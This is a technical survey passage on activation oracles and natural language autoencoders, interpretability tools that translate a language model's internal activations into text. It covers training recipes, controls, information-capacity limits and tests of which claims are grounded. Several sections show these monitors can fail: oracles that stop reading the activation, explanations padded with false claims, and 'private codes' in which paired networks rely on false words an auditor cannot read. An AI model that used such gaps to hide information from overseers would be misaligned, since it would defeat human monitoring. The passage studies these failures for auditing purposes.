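The failures are harder to interpret than the results of the reversed test, because a target can learn a fact without representing it at the layer and token that the decoder reads. No decoder could then recover it there. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles, using a prompt that contained only the person's name. With open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training data. Accuracy was 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles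 were not trained on the facts, so the improvement suggests that they can read some knowledge from the target. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the open targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge may be weakly represented.

Training an oracle on the target's own activations doesn't necessarily make it better at reading them. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned models to hide a secret word and trained a separate oracle on each. For models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret recovered it 35% of the time.

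The secret word was still detectable inside the oracles that failed to name it, so it was lost as they produced the answer. One plausible explanation is that the word was present in all of the oracle's training activations. It therefore couldn't help distinguish one training answer from another, and training didn't reward the oracle for reporting it. This would be a partial collapse, in which the decoder ignores the part of the code that an auditor wants to know about.

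### The influence of the question

If the decoder can draw on the question instead of the activation, rewording the question can change the answer while the activation stays the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, they compared asking why the assistant gave an answer with asking whether it did so out of ethical concern. The second question already contains a possible explanation.

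Their oracles also made up reasons to fit the question. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one produced an explanation about memorable brand names. Some oracles that had trained heavily on reproducing the preceding tokens failed in the opposite way and kept reproducing them, whatever the question was. A decoder can therefore rely too heavily on either the question or the code, and learning to use the code doesn't guarantee that it answers the question.

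A fixed preference for one answer can hide the fact that a decoder uses its code. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that some oracles usually answered "No" whatever the question. In a test for flattery of the user, one oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still varied with the activation. Ranking the examples by that gap gave an AUROC of 0.83, which means that a randomly chosen positive example ranked above a randomly chosen negative one 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking compares activations under the same question, so a constant preference for "No" doesn't change the order.

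Preferences that depend on the order of the options need another control. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to find out whether a model represents its situation as an evaluation or as real use. The paper presents the two options to the oracle in both orders and averages the results, which offsets a tendency to pick the option mentioned last.

Bauer and colleagues also reduced the influence of the other inputs during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had a language model write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Making the inserted activation larger raised it slightly further. They suspect that a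 single token doesn't normally determine a language model's whole answer, and that a larger vector helps to counteract this tendency.

### Uplift over reading the transcript

An answer can depend on the activation and still give an investigator no new information. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring whether interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour.

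They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour recurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the function's parameters were called a and b instead of max and min, it made the mistake once in 30. They used such experiments to build 1,294 claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could call one tool up to five times per claim.

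| What the predictor had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was similar with a second target model and with predictors from two other companies, though one of these predictors did much worse with the autoencoders. The tools did affect the predictor's judgements, since the oracle reversed them on about a tenth of the claims, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. All three tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other.

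The test is demanding because the transcript already contains so much information. In the randomNum example, the parameter names are in the prompt, and a capable reader can suspect them without seeing the activations. When the target is a secret word, the transcript is designed not to contain it, so the activations can add much more. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning a model to have a secret leaves unusual content in its activations that is easy to spot. Natural behaviour more often depends on something ordinary in the prompt. Their result is therefore consistent with the successes on hidden words, but it is a reason to doubt that those successes carry over to everyday audits.

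### Controls for an activation reader

Three comparisons separate the possible sources of an answer. The first two keep the decoder and the question fixed and change only the activation.

One can measure how much of an answer comes from the question and the decoder's own knowledge by replacing the activation with the average activation or leaving it out. If the answer doesn't change, the activation wasn't needed. Using the average is probably safer, because a decoder that has always trained with an activation may behave oddly without one.

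One can test whether the answer reflects the target's knowledge rather than its prompt by swapping in another target's activation on the same prompt. For example, one target could be trained on the invented biographies and the other not. If the swap changes the decoder's answer, the answer probably depends on the target's knowledge. Swapping in an activation from a different prompt wouldn't test this, because that activation also encodes different text. Li and colleagues propose a similar test for cases where the target and the decoder would respond differently to the same input.

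To measure what activations add for an investigator, the control is a capable model that reads the full text without them, and the result depends heavily on how capable that model is. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. Across 32 wordings of the prompt, it was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that the activations held information that Qwen3-8B couldn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either input, so an investigator with access to the stronger model would have had little use for the activations in this test.

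## Building an autoencoder whose code is English text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a text about an activation, and the text is scored during training by how well a second network can rebuild the activation from it. Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA needs neither a question, which can supply part of the answer, nor training examples with known answers.

In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design called a Consistency Lens, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Slava Chalnev published a working version in March 2026 (*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published theirs that May. Most later work uses the May recipe.

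### From an activation to a text and back

The system starts with three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The other two, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, then learn their own tasks.

Let $h$ be the target's activation at layer $\ell$ and one token position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. They use a layer two thirds of the way through each of the Claude models they compare.

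A language model normally turns each input token into a vector called an embedding. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text. A special token in the prompt marks where the vector goes, and the activation, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, replaces that token's embedding. The verbalizer then generates an explanation $z$ by sampling each token from its predicted distribution.

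The reconstructor reads the explanation inside a short prompt that presents it as a text to summarize. It has only the first $\ell$ layers of the original network. Its output is an affine map of the vector $u$ that it computes at the last token,

$$\hat h = Au + b,$$

with a learned matrix $A$ and vector $b$. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain why the map is necessary. The vector $u$ is the network's state after reading a description, while $h$ is its state while reading the original text, and the two lie in different regions of the same space.

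Cutting off the upper layers also means the reconstructor needs less compute. *NLA Models*, by the Hugging Face user kitft, lists a verbalizer of 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor of 47 billion for Llama-3.3-70B.

### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Both networks learn to reduce the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|h)}\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$$

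Here $q(z|h)$ is the verbalizer's distribution over texts. The raw loss is hard to interpret, because activations that are all alike are easy to reconstruct. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares it with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.75 and the autoencoder's error is 0.225, the FVE is 0.7.

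When the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared distance equals $2(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) write the training reward as $-2(1-\cos)$. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles to the activation and −4 for one in the opposite direction.

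### Starting from summaries

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first initialized both networks as plain copies of the target. Training was unstable because the verbalizer had never received a layer-$\ell$ activation in place of an embedding and wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose, so good reconstruction doesn't require readable text.

They therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and record the activation at the last token. For each passage, they ask Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be thinking as it predicts the next words, and to list the four or five most important features. The last feature has to describe the very end of the passage. One passage about a political purge in Korea stops in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's list begins with the need to complete the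 name of the dynasty.

The verbalizer then learns to produce each summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are guesses about the activation, because Claude is given the passage but not the target's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this builds unknown biases into the text. They use mostly ordinary documents rather than chats, partly because these contain no assistant whose thoughts Claude might try to guess.

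### Choosing the size of the inserted activation

During the warm start, the verbalizer predicts each word of a summary from the preceding words and the activation. It can therefore fail as a text VAE's decoder can, by learning what such summaries usually look like and ignoring the activation.

The constant $\alpha$ affects how well the verbalizer can read the activation. In the open models, the best values are much larger than the length of a typical token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, though they haven't studied this carefully, that a large vector may pass through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can already interpret a layer-$\ell$ activation.

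To choose $\alpha$, they run the verbalizer's supervised training twice at each candidate value, once with the correct summaries and once with summaries assigned to activations at random. They pick the value with the largest gap between the final losses:

$$\text{gap}(\alpha) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}(\alpha) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}(\alpha)$$

(The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, but its wording describes this one.)

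With random pairs, the activation $h$ contains no information about the summary $s$, so the best possible verbalizer ignores it and reaches a loss equal to the entropy $H(s)$. With true pairs, the best possible loss is $H(s|h)$. The difference is the mutual information $I(s;h)$, so the gap between a real network's two losses estimates how much of that information the verbalizer has learned to use.

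Suppose summaries are 100 tokens long, and the loss is 2.0 nats per token with random pairs and 1.7 with true ones. The activation then contributes about 30 nats to each summary. If $\alpha$ were too small for the verbalizer to read the activation, both losses would be 2.0. The loss on true pairs alone isn't enough to detect this, because it also depends on how predictable the summaries' style is. Predictable style lowers both losses equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

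This control is cleaner than swapping codes in a trained model, where a misleading code inflates the rise in loss. The verbalizer trained on random pairs has learned not to rely on the activation, so a mismatched one doesn't inflate its loss. But if it saw the same random pairs many times, it could memorise them, which would distort the gap.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the gap is also less reliable as a comparison because a larger $\alpha$ can shift the loss substantially before training starts. The gap also rewards only information that appears in Claude's summaries. But it requires no reinforcement learning, and the best $\alpha$ was reasonably stable across models. It was near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which now serves as a rule of thumb. The team did not retune $\alpha$ during reinforcement learning, although the verbalizer is sensitive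 to it. In informal tests, replacing the constant with a learned affine map worked slightly better.

### Regression for one network, reinforcement learning for the other

After the warm start, training needs no more summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, and both networks update on them.

The reconstructor's update is one gradient step of ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs, the original activations as targets, and squared error as the loss.

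The verbalizer can't learn this way. In a Gaussian VAE the code is $\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, so a gradient can pass from the decoder through the code and adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A word is a discrete choice, and no gradient can move "rabbit" slightly towards "mouse". The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r(h,z) = -\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2.$$

For the open models, the algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several explanations of the same activation and compares their rewards. Suppose four explanations have rewards of −0.30, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.20. The average is −0.25, so training makes the fourth explanation more likely and the first less likely. The reward applies to the whole text, so training also reinforces any false claim in an otherwise helpful explanation.

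Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also take the logarithm of the error, and they penalize the verbalizer for moving away from its warm-started version, which helps keep the text readable. Within a step, each network's update treats the other network as fixed. Bazzani and Mossing trained on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, with eight explanations for each of 256 activations per step, about a million in total.

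The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps and ends between 0.6 and 0.8. On Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100s. The released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B is part of a pair with an FVE of 0.752 (kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*). *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reran the recipe on three open models and got about 0.75.

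A higher FVE doesn't mean a better autoencoder when the target models differ. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its explanations contained known information. The target models' activations vary in different ways, and the training budgets also differed.

### The same parts in a VAE

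| Part | Variational autoencoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation | Verbalizer |
| Code | Random vector | Sampled text |
| Decoder | Network that assigns probabilities to the data | Reconstructor |
| Distortion | Negative log-likelihood of the data | Squared distance to the activation |
| Charge for information | KL divergence from a fixed prior | None |
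| How the encoder learns | Gradient through the code | Reinforcement learning |

The two kinds of distortion are similar. Lek and colleagues point out that, for vectors of length 1, the squared-error reward is, up to scale and a constant, the log-likelihood under a distribution on the sphere centred on the reconstructor's output. The average log-likelihood gives a lower bound on the information that the texts carry about the activations, just as $H-D$ does for a VAE.

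The charge for information is the real difference. An NLA does have a KL penalty, but it compares the verbalizer with its warm-started version $q_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|h)\,\|\,q_0(z|h)\big) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The prior $p(z)$ of a VAE is the same for every input, so any dependence of the code on the input adds to the KL term, but the distribution $q_0$ already depends on the activation. Suppose half of all activations concern cats and half dogs, and the warm-started verbalizer writes "cat" or "dog" accordingly. If training doesn't change this behavior, the penalty is zero, although the word carries $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A VAE whose prior gave each word probability 1/2 would have a KL term of 0.69 nats for every input.

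The length of the text limits how much information an NLA's code can carry. A VQ-VAE has a similar limit, because its code also comes from a fixed set of possibilities. Up to that limit, the encoder can add information without an explicit penalty.

### Why an empty text doesn't pay

If the verbalizer wrote the same text for every activation, or chose its text at random, the reconstructor could do no better than return the mean activation, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be 0.

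If the reconstructor must return a vector of length 1, a constant text does even worse. Let $m$ be the length of the mean activation. The best constant answer points in the direction of the mean and has an error of $2-2m$, as a formula from Lek and colleagues implies. The error of guessing the mean itself is $1-m^2$, so

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{2-2m}{1-m^2} = -\frac{1-m}{1+m}.$$

For $m=0.5$, this is −0.33.

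The KL penalty doesn't favour an empty text either, since the warm-started verbalizer already writes different texts for different activations.

A training run that collapsed could still get stuck there. If the texts contained no information, regression would teach the reconstructor to return the same vector whatever text it was given. All explanations of an activation would then get the same reward, so GRPO would have no differences to learn from. The warm start helps avoid this because both networks begin reinforcement learning with texts that already explain a third of the variance.

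### Chalnev's version

Chalnev trained a similar pair on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with texts of 128 tokens. (The post names the networks the other way round, so its "decoder" is the verbalizer.) For the warm start, the verbalizer learned from about 50,000 examples, a mixture of LatentQA questions and predictions of the tokens around an activation, instead of summaries. Chalnev then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO, with four texts per activation and the cosine as the reward.

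The KL penalty in this version compares the verbalizer with the original language model, which is conditioned only on the text generated so far, not on the prompt or the activation. That distribution is the same for every activation, so it is a prior in the VAE's sense, and the penalty does discourage the text from carrying information about the activation. Chalnev added the penalty to keep the text coherent. But if its weight were high enough, the best verbalizer would ignore the activation and write what the language model would write anyway, which is total collapse.

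The reconstructions reached a cosine of about 0.8, which can't be converted into an FVE without the length of the mean activation, $m$. The FVE would be 0.6 if $m=0$ and 0.47 if $m=0.5$. A constant answer would score a cosine of $m$, so a cosine alone can make reconstruction look better than it is.

As a check, Chalnev reconstructed 1,000 activations from their texts and looked for the original nearest to each reconstruction. The nearest original was the right one 95.7% of the time. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits ($\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$), and Chalnev concludes that the result mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the result the earliest evidence that the objective produces text that identifies activations without describing them.

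Other tests support that reading. Chalnev compared the texts with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. GPT-5 read each text and answered a yes-or-no question about the source. For the activation at the final token, the probe identified sentiment with 88.5% accuracy and GPT-5 with 72.5%. The probe identified the source's language with 99.5% accuracy, while GPT-5 scored 50.7%, which is chance level. Adding multilingual text to the training data raised GPT-5's accuracy on language to 78.5%, so the activation had already contained that information.

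### How much a text can carry

A sequence of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ can take at most $|V|^n$ values, so it carries at most $n\log_2|V|$ bits. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) notes this limit when comparing text with vector codes. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17.2 bits. An explanation of 150 tokens, the limit in Lek and colleagues' evaluations, therefore carries at most about 2,580 bits.

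The activations of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions. Suppose they followed a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. Recovering a fraction $F$ of the variance would then take at least

$$\frac{3584}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-F}$$

bits. This is the linear VAE's $\tfrac12\log(\lambda_j/v)$, added up over equal directions, with $v/\lambda_j$ equal to the unexplained share. For an FVE of 0.7, it comes to about 3,110 bits, more than the text can hold. At 0.75, roughly what the released pair achieves, it is 3,584 bits, or one per dimension. With 2,580 bits, the highest possible FVE would be 0.63.

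The 2,580-bit limit is also very generous, since most sequences of 150 tokens are gibberish. If readable English carries about three bits per token (an assumed figure), a 150-token explanation contains about 450 bits, and the highest possible FVE for equal variances is only 0.16. Some of those bits are wasted because the verbalizer samples its words, which makes part of the wording random.

The activations must therefore be much easier to describe than an equal-variance Gaussian. One way this can happen is that a few directions hold most of the variance. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that the variances follow a power law, with the $k$-th largest proportional to $k^{-a}$ for some exponent $a$. The exponent makes an enormous difference to the number of bits. These are the minimums for a Gaussian with 3,584 dimensions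 and an FVE of 0.7:

| Exponent $a$ | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (equal variances) | 3,110 |
| 0.5 | 2,640 |
| 1 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 12 |

With an exponent of 1, the shortest description covers only the strongest 700 or so directions and leaves out the other 2,900. With an extreme exponent of 1.5, 13 directions are enough. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of curve to activations inside feed-forward layers, which differ from the ones an NLA reads. At exponents of 1.5 or more, a tenth of the directions hold over 90% of the variance. At about 0.8, more than half of the directions are needed to reach that share.

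Clustering is another possible explanation besides uneven variance. A Gaussian takes the most bits to describe for any given set of variances, so clustered activations could take fewer. If activations formed tight clusters, one for each possible last token, 17 bits would identify the cluster even if the clusters were spread evenly in all directions. Real activations probably have both uneven variance and clusters.

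Bazzani and Mossing provide direct evidence that few bits are enough. They trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the source text instead of an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. Twelve tokens carry at most 207 bits. If the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B's activations had equal variances, 207 bits could explain only 7% of the variance. The result also suggests that quoting or guessing the end of the text is an easy strategy for a verbalizer. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions, its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out copying the entire source by training on passages longer than the explanations.

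Uneven variance lets a short text score well, but it also makes the score depend mostly on the high-variance directions. A direction that holds 0.1% of the variance can raise the FVE by at most 0.001, however much it matters to an auditor. Chalnev's arithmetic test may be an example. The target model processed sums with two-digit answers, and a linear probe recovered the first digit from the activation every time. The texts contained that digit 52% of the time and never gave the full answer. The verbalizer may not have learned to extract the digit, but including it in the text may also have improved reconstruction very little.

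## Testing which parts of the text the reconstructor uses

An FVE of 0.7 describes an explanation as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the reconstructor relies on every sentence or only on a few words at the end. An auditor who wants to act on one sentence needs to know which. Most tests change the text, run the reconstructor again and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets.

### Rewriting the whole text

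The simplest test changes the wording but keeps the meaning. If a paraphrase ruins the reconstruction, the two networks have been relying on something a human reader would miss, such as the choice between two synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations of Claude's activations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training.

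Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One compressed each explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims. The team expected this, because both rewrites remove information. The second result is still a little worrying, because at least one of two contradictory claims is false, and the reconstructor may have been getting some of its information from false claims.

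*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests harsher changes on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. It scores each reconstruction by its cosine similarity to the original activation, rescaled so that mismatched pairs average 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
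| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor needs the content words, but words with roughly the same meaning also work. It also needs them in order, perhaps partly because the end of an explanation describes the last token of the source, and shuffling scatters that description.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Kevin Denamganaï, reports a similar result for a released Qwen2.5-7B pair. A paraphrase by a model outside the pair typically moved the reconstruction by 2% of the angle between the original reconstruction and the one for a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15%. However, 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than 25%, and reading them did not show which ones would.

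Paraphrasing can detect only a code that depends on wording. If a verbalizer wrote "market" whenever the source mentioned a forest, and the reconstructor had learned this, this code would survive translation into French because the translation would still mention a market.

### Deleting claims

Deleting one claim at a time shows which claims the reconstruction depends on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6, using a smaller Claude model to split each explanation into claims and check them against the source text. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the source did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the effect of a deletion is only weak evidence about whether a particular claim is true.

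The team also uses repetition as a sign that a claim is true. They generated explanations for the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations for the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

In open models, the effect of larger deletions depends heavily on which paragraphs are removed. The explanations usually have three paragraphs, and the last one describes the final token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* argues that this last paragraph is likely to matter most, because the final token is probably much more important to the reconstruction than general remarks about the text. Removing it does ruin the reconstruction, while removing both of the others hardly changes it.

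The pattern may not hold for every kind of text. On school mathematics problems, *NLA thought anchors* found that the first sentence mattered most, both for the reconstruction and for whether the explanation contained the final answer. The deletion test is therefore worth repeating on the kind of text one wants to audit.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Deleting a claim can't show whether the reconstructor uses its details. Suppose an explanation of a passage on Korean history mentions King Jungjong. Deleting that claim removes both the name and a hint that the passage concerns Korean kings. Replacing King Jungjong with King Sejong changes only the name and keeps the hint.

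Dingeto's audit makes one such change, a flip, for each specific claim. If $\tilde r(z)$ is the score of explanation $z$, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same explanation with claim $c$ flipped, the drop is

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}),$$

and the claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims about ordinary web text, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Random variation can't account for the low figures, because flips that carried no signal almost never changed the score by as much as 0.02.

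Dingeto treats the figure of about 2% as a lower bound because the method is insensitive. One control ranked candidate topics by their effect on the reconstruction, and the ranking recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, though a test on topics is only a rough guide to how well the method detects specific claims.

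The insensitivity has at least two likely causes. An explanation often repeats a fact, so the reconstructor can still get it from elsewhere in the text after a single flip. A fact may also take up too little of the activation to affect the score much. If a flip exactly reverses a component that holds 0.1% of the squared length of an otherwise perfect reconstruction, the cosine falls by only 0.002, a tenth of the lowest threshold.

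The activation may also lack the details. Linear probes recovered specific facts from single activations about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. When the details are missing, a verbalizer that has to write a specific-sounding sentence can only guess them, and the guesses don't help the reconstructor.

The measured grounding depends on the quality of the edits. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid flips only 68% of the time, and its invalid edits usually rewrote nearby text as well. This inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The reported figures use edits from a second model, which made valid flips 99% of the time. Replacing the claim's words with neutral filler takes less compute and agreed almost perfectly with the second model's flips about which claims were grounded.

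### Ranking an explanation against rivals

An auditor often has to choose between two accounts of the same activation. To test whether the reconstructor can make this choice, Denamganaï used it to turn each candidate account into an activation, then ranked the candidates by the cosine similarity between that activation and the real one. The original explanation counted as the true account, and each conversation had up to eight alternatives.

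The original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons against versions with one claim changed, and the 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes chance. Versions with two or four changed claims were about as hard to reject.

In one case, the altered explanation said "copyright" where the original said "trademark". Changing one token turned the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but it was already 22 degrees away from the real activation. The change was almost at right angles to the existing error, so the new error was roughly

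$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}.$$

That is an increase of 0.06 degrees, the same as the measured average for one-claim rivals. Light paraphrases that kept every claim raised the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, so the ranking places a false account that keeps the original wording above a true one that has been reworded.

The test favored the reconstructor because it had trained with the verbalizer and because the ranking used the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But the comparison assumes that the original explanation is true. If the original claim was false, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason to expect a worse reconstruction. This may have happened often, so 60.2% could understate how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones.

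### Training on false summaries

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also discusses an August 2026 experiment that altered the warm start instead of the finished text. The researchers trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and varied only the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start. With ordinary summaries, the FVE reached 0.70.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with that sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of its 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation carries no information, but it uses up part of the 150-token limit, so the verbalizer gets a higher reward by writing something else.

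The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. This bias was harder to separate from the useful content, but the share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. By the end, two in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove a bias from the warm start if the bias takes up space without helping the reconstruction.

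Training did not remove false claims. In the third experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the source but false. For instance, it turned an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art into a text claiming that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each was true of its source. The researchers call claims that are true of the source "plausible", because nobody knows what the activation represents.

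| Warm-start summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstruct activations almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate. Lek and colleagues found the same on three open models, where invented content increased as reconstruction improved, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude models.

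One explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a small amount of true content. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the source correctly. The researchers therefore trained another autoencoder on only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the final token. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps. In a later informal run, they trained a verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens instead of describing the text. Its quotes were poor and read like loose imitations of the source, but the FVE again reached 0.67.

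The other explanation is that the false claims are informative. If Claude tends to invent similar falsehoods for similar texts, the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood indicates. Flipping the false claims one at a time would help decide between the explanations, because the reconstruction should get worse only if the reconstructor uses those claims.

These results come from one fairly old 7B model and 20,000 training documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, although its FVE was 0.61, lower than the 7B model's. About 64% of its claims about themes were true, as were 28% of its claims that named an entity and 24% of its claims about specific details. Different models judged the claims in the two studies, so the gap in accuracy is approximate, but it is too large for the judges alone to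 explain. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show what the training objective allows and shouldn't be taken as an error rate for stronger models.

### Private codes and a second reconstructor

A private code is wording that the reconstructor relies on even though its ordinary meaning is false. Detecting one with certainty requires knowing what is true, so Dingeto built a small artificial setting. The target models trained on stories that followed a template. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, each chosen at random. The activation came from a point after the object but before the activity, so it couldn't contain information about the activity or the ending.

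One explanation from this setting had a score of 0.94. With a threshold of 0.05, three of its claims were grounded, and all three were false:

| Part of the story | True value | Explanation | Drop when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

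The activity is the clearest case of the two networks using a word as a free symbol for something else. The activation could not contain the activity, yet flipping "paint" damaged the reconstruction most. With eight possible activities, the choice of word could carry up to three bits.

Joint training makes such codes easy to form. Suppose the verbalizer happens to write "market" slightly more often for stories set in a forest. The reconstructor learns by regression from whatever the verbalizer writes, so it starts to treat "market" as a sign of a forest. Writing "market" for forest stories then gets a higher reward, so the verbalizer does it more often. Once this has happened, the reconstruction reward does not favour the word "forest".

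Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, across two kinds of story. In the affected parts of the template, the share of grounded claims was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share of true claims.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's output. If the false words had been a generally useful way to describe the activation, the new reconstructor should have been able to use them too. Instead, the share of grounded claims in the affected parts fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. The result was nearly the same when the new reconstructor had trained on differently phrased sentences that shared only the key words.

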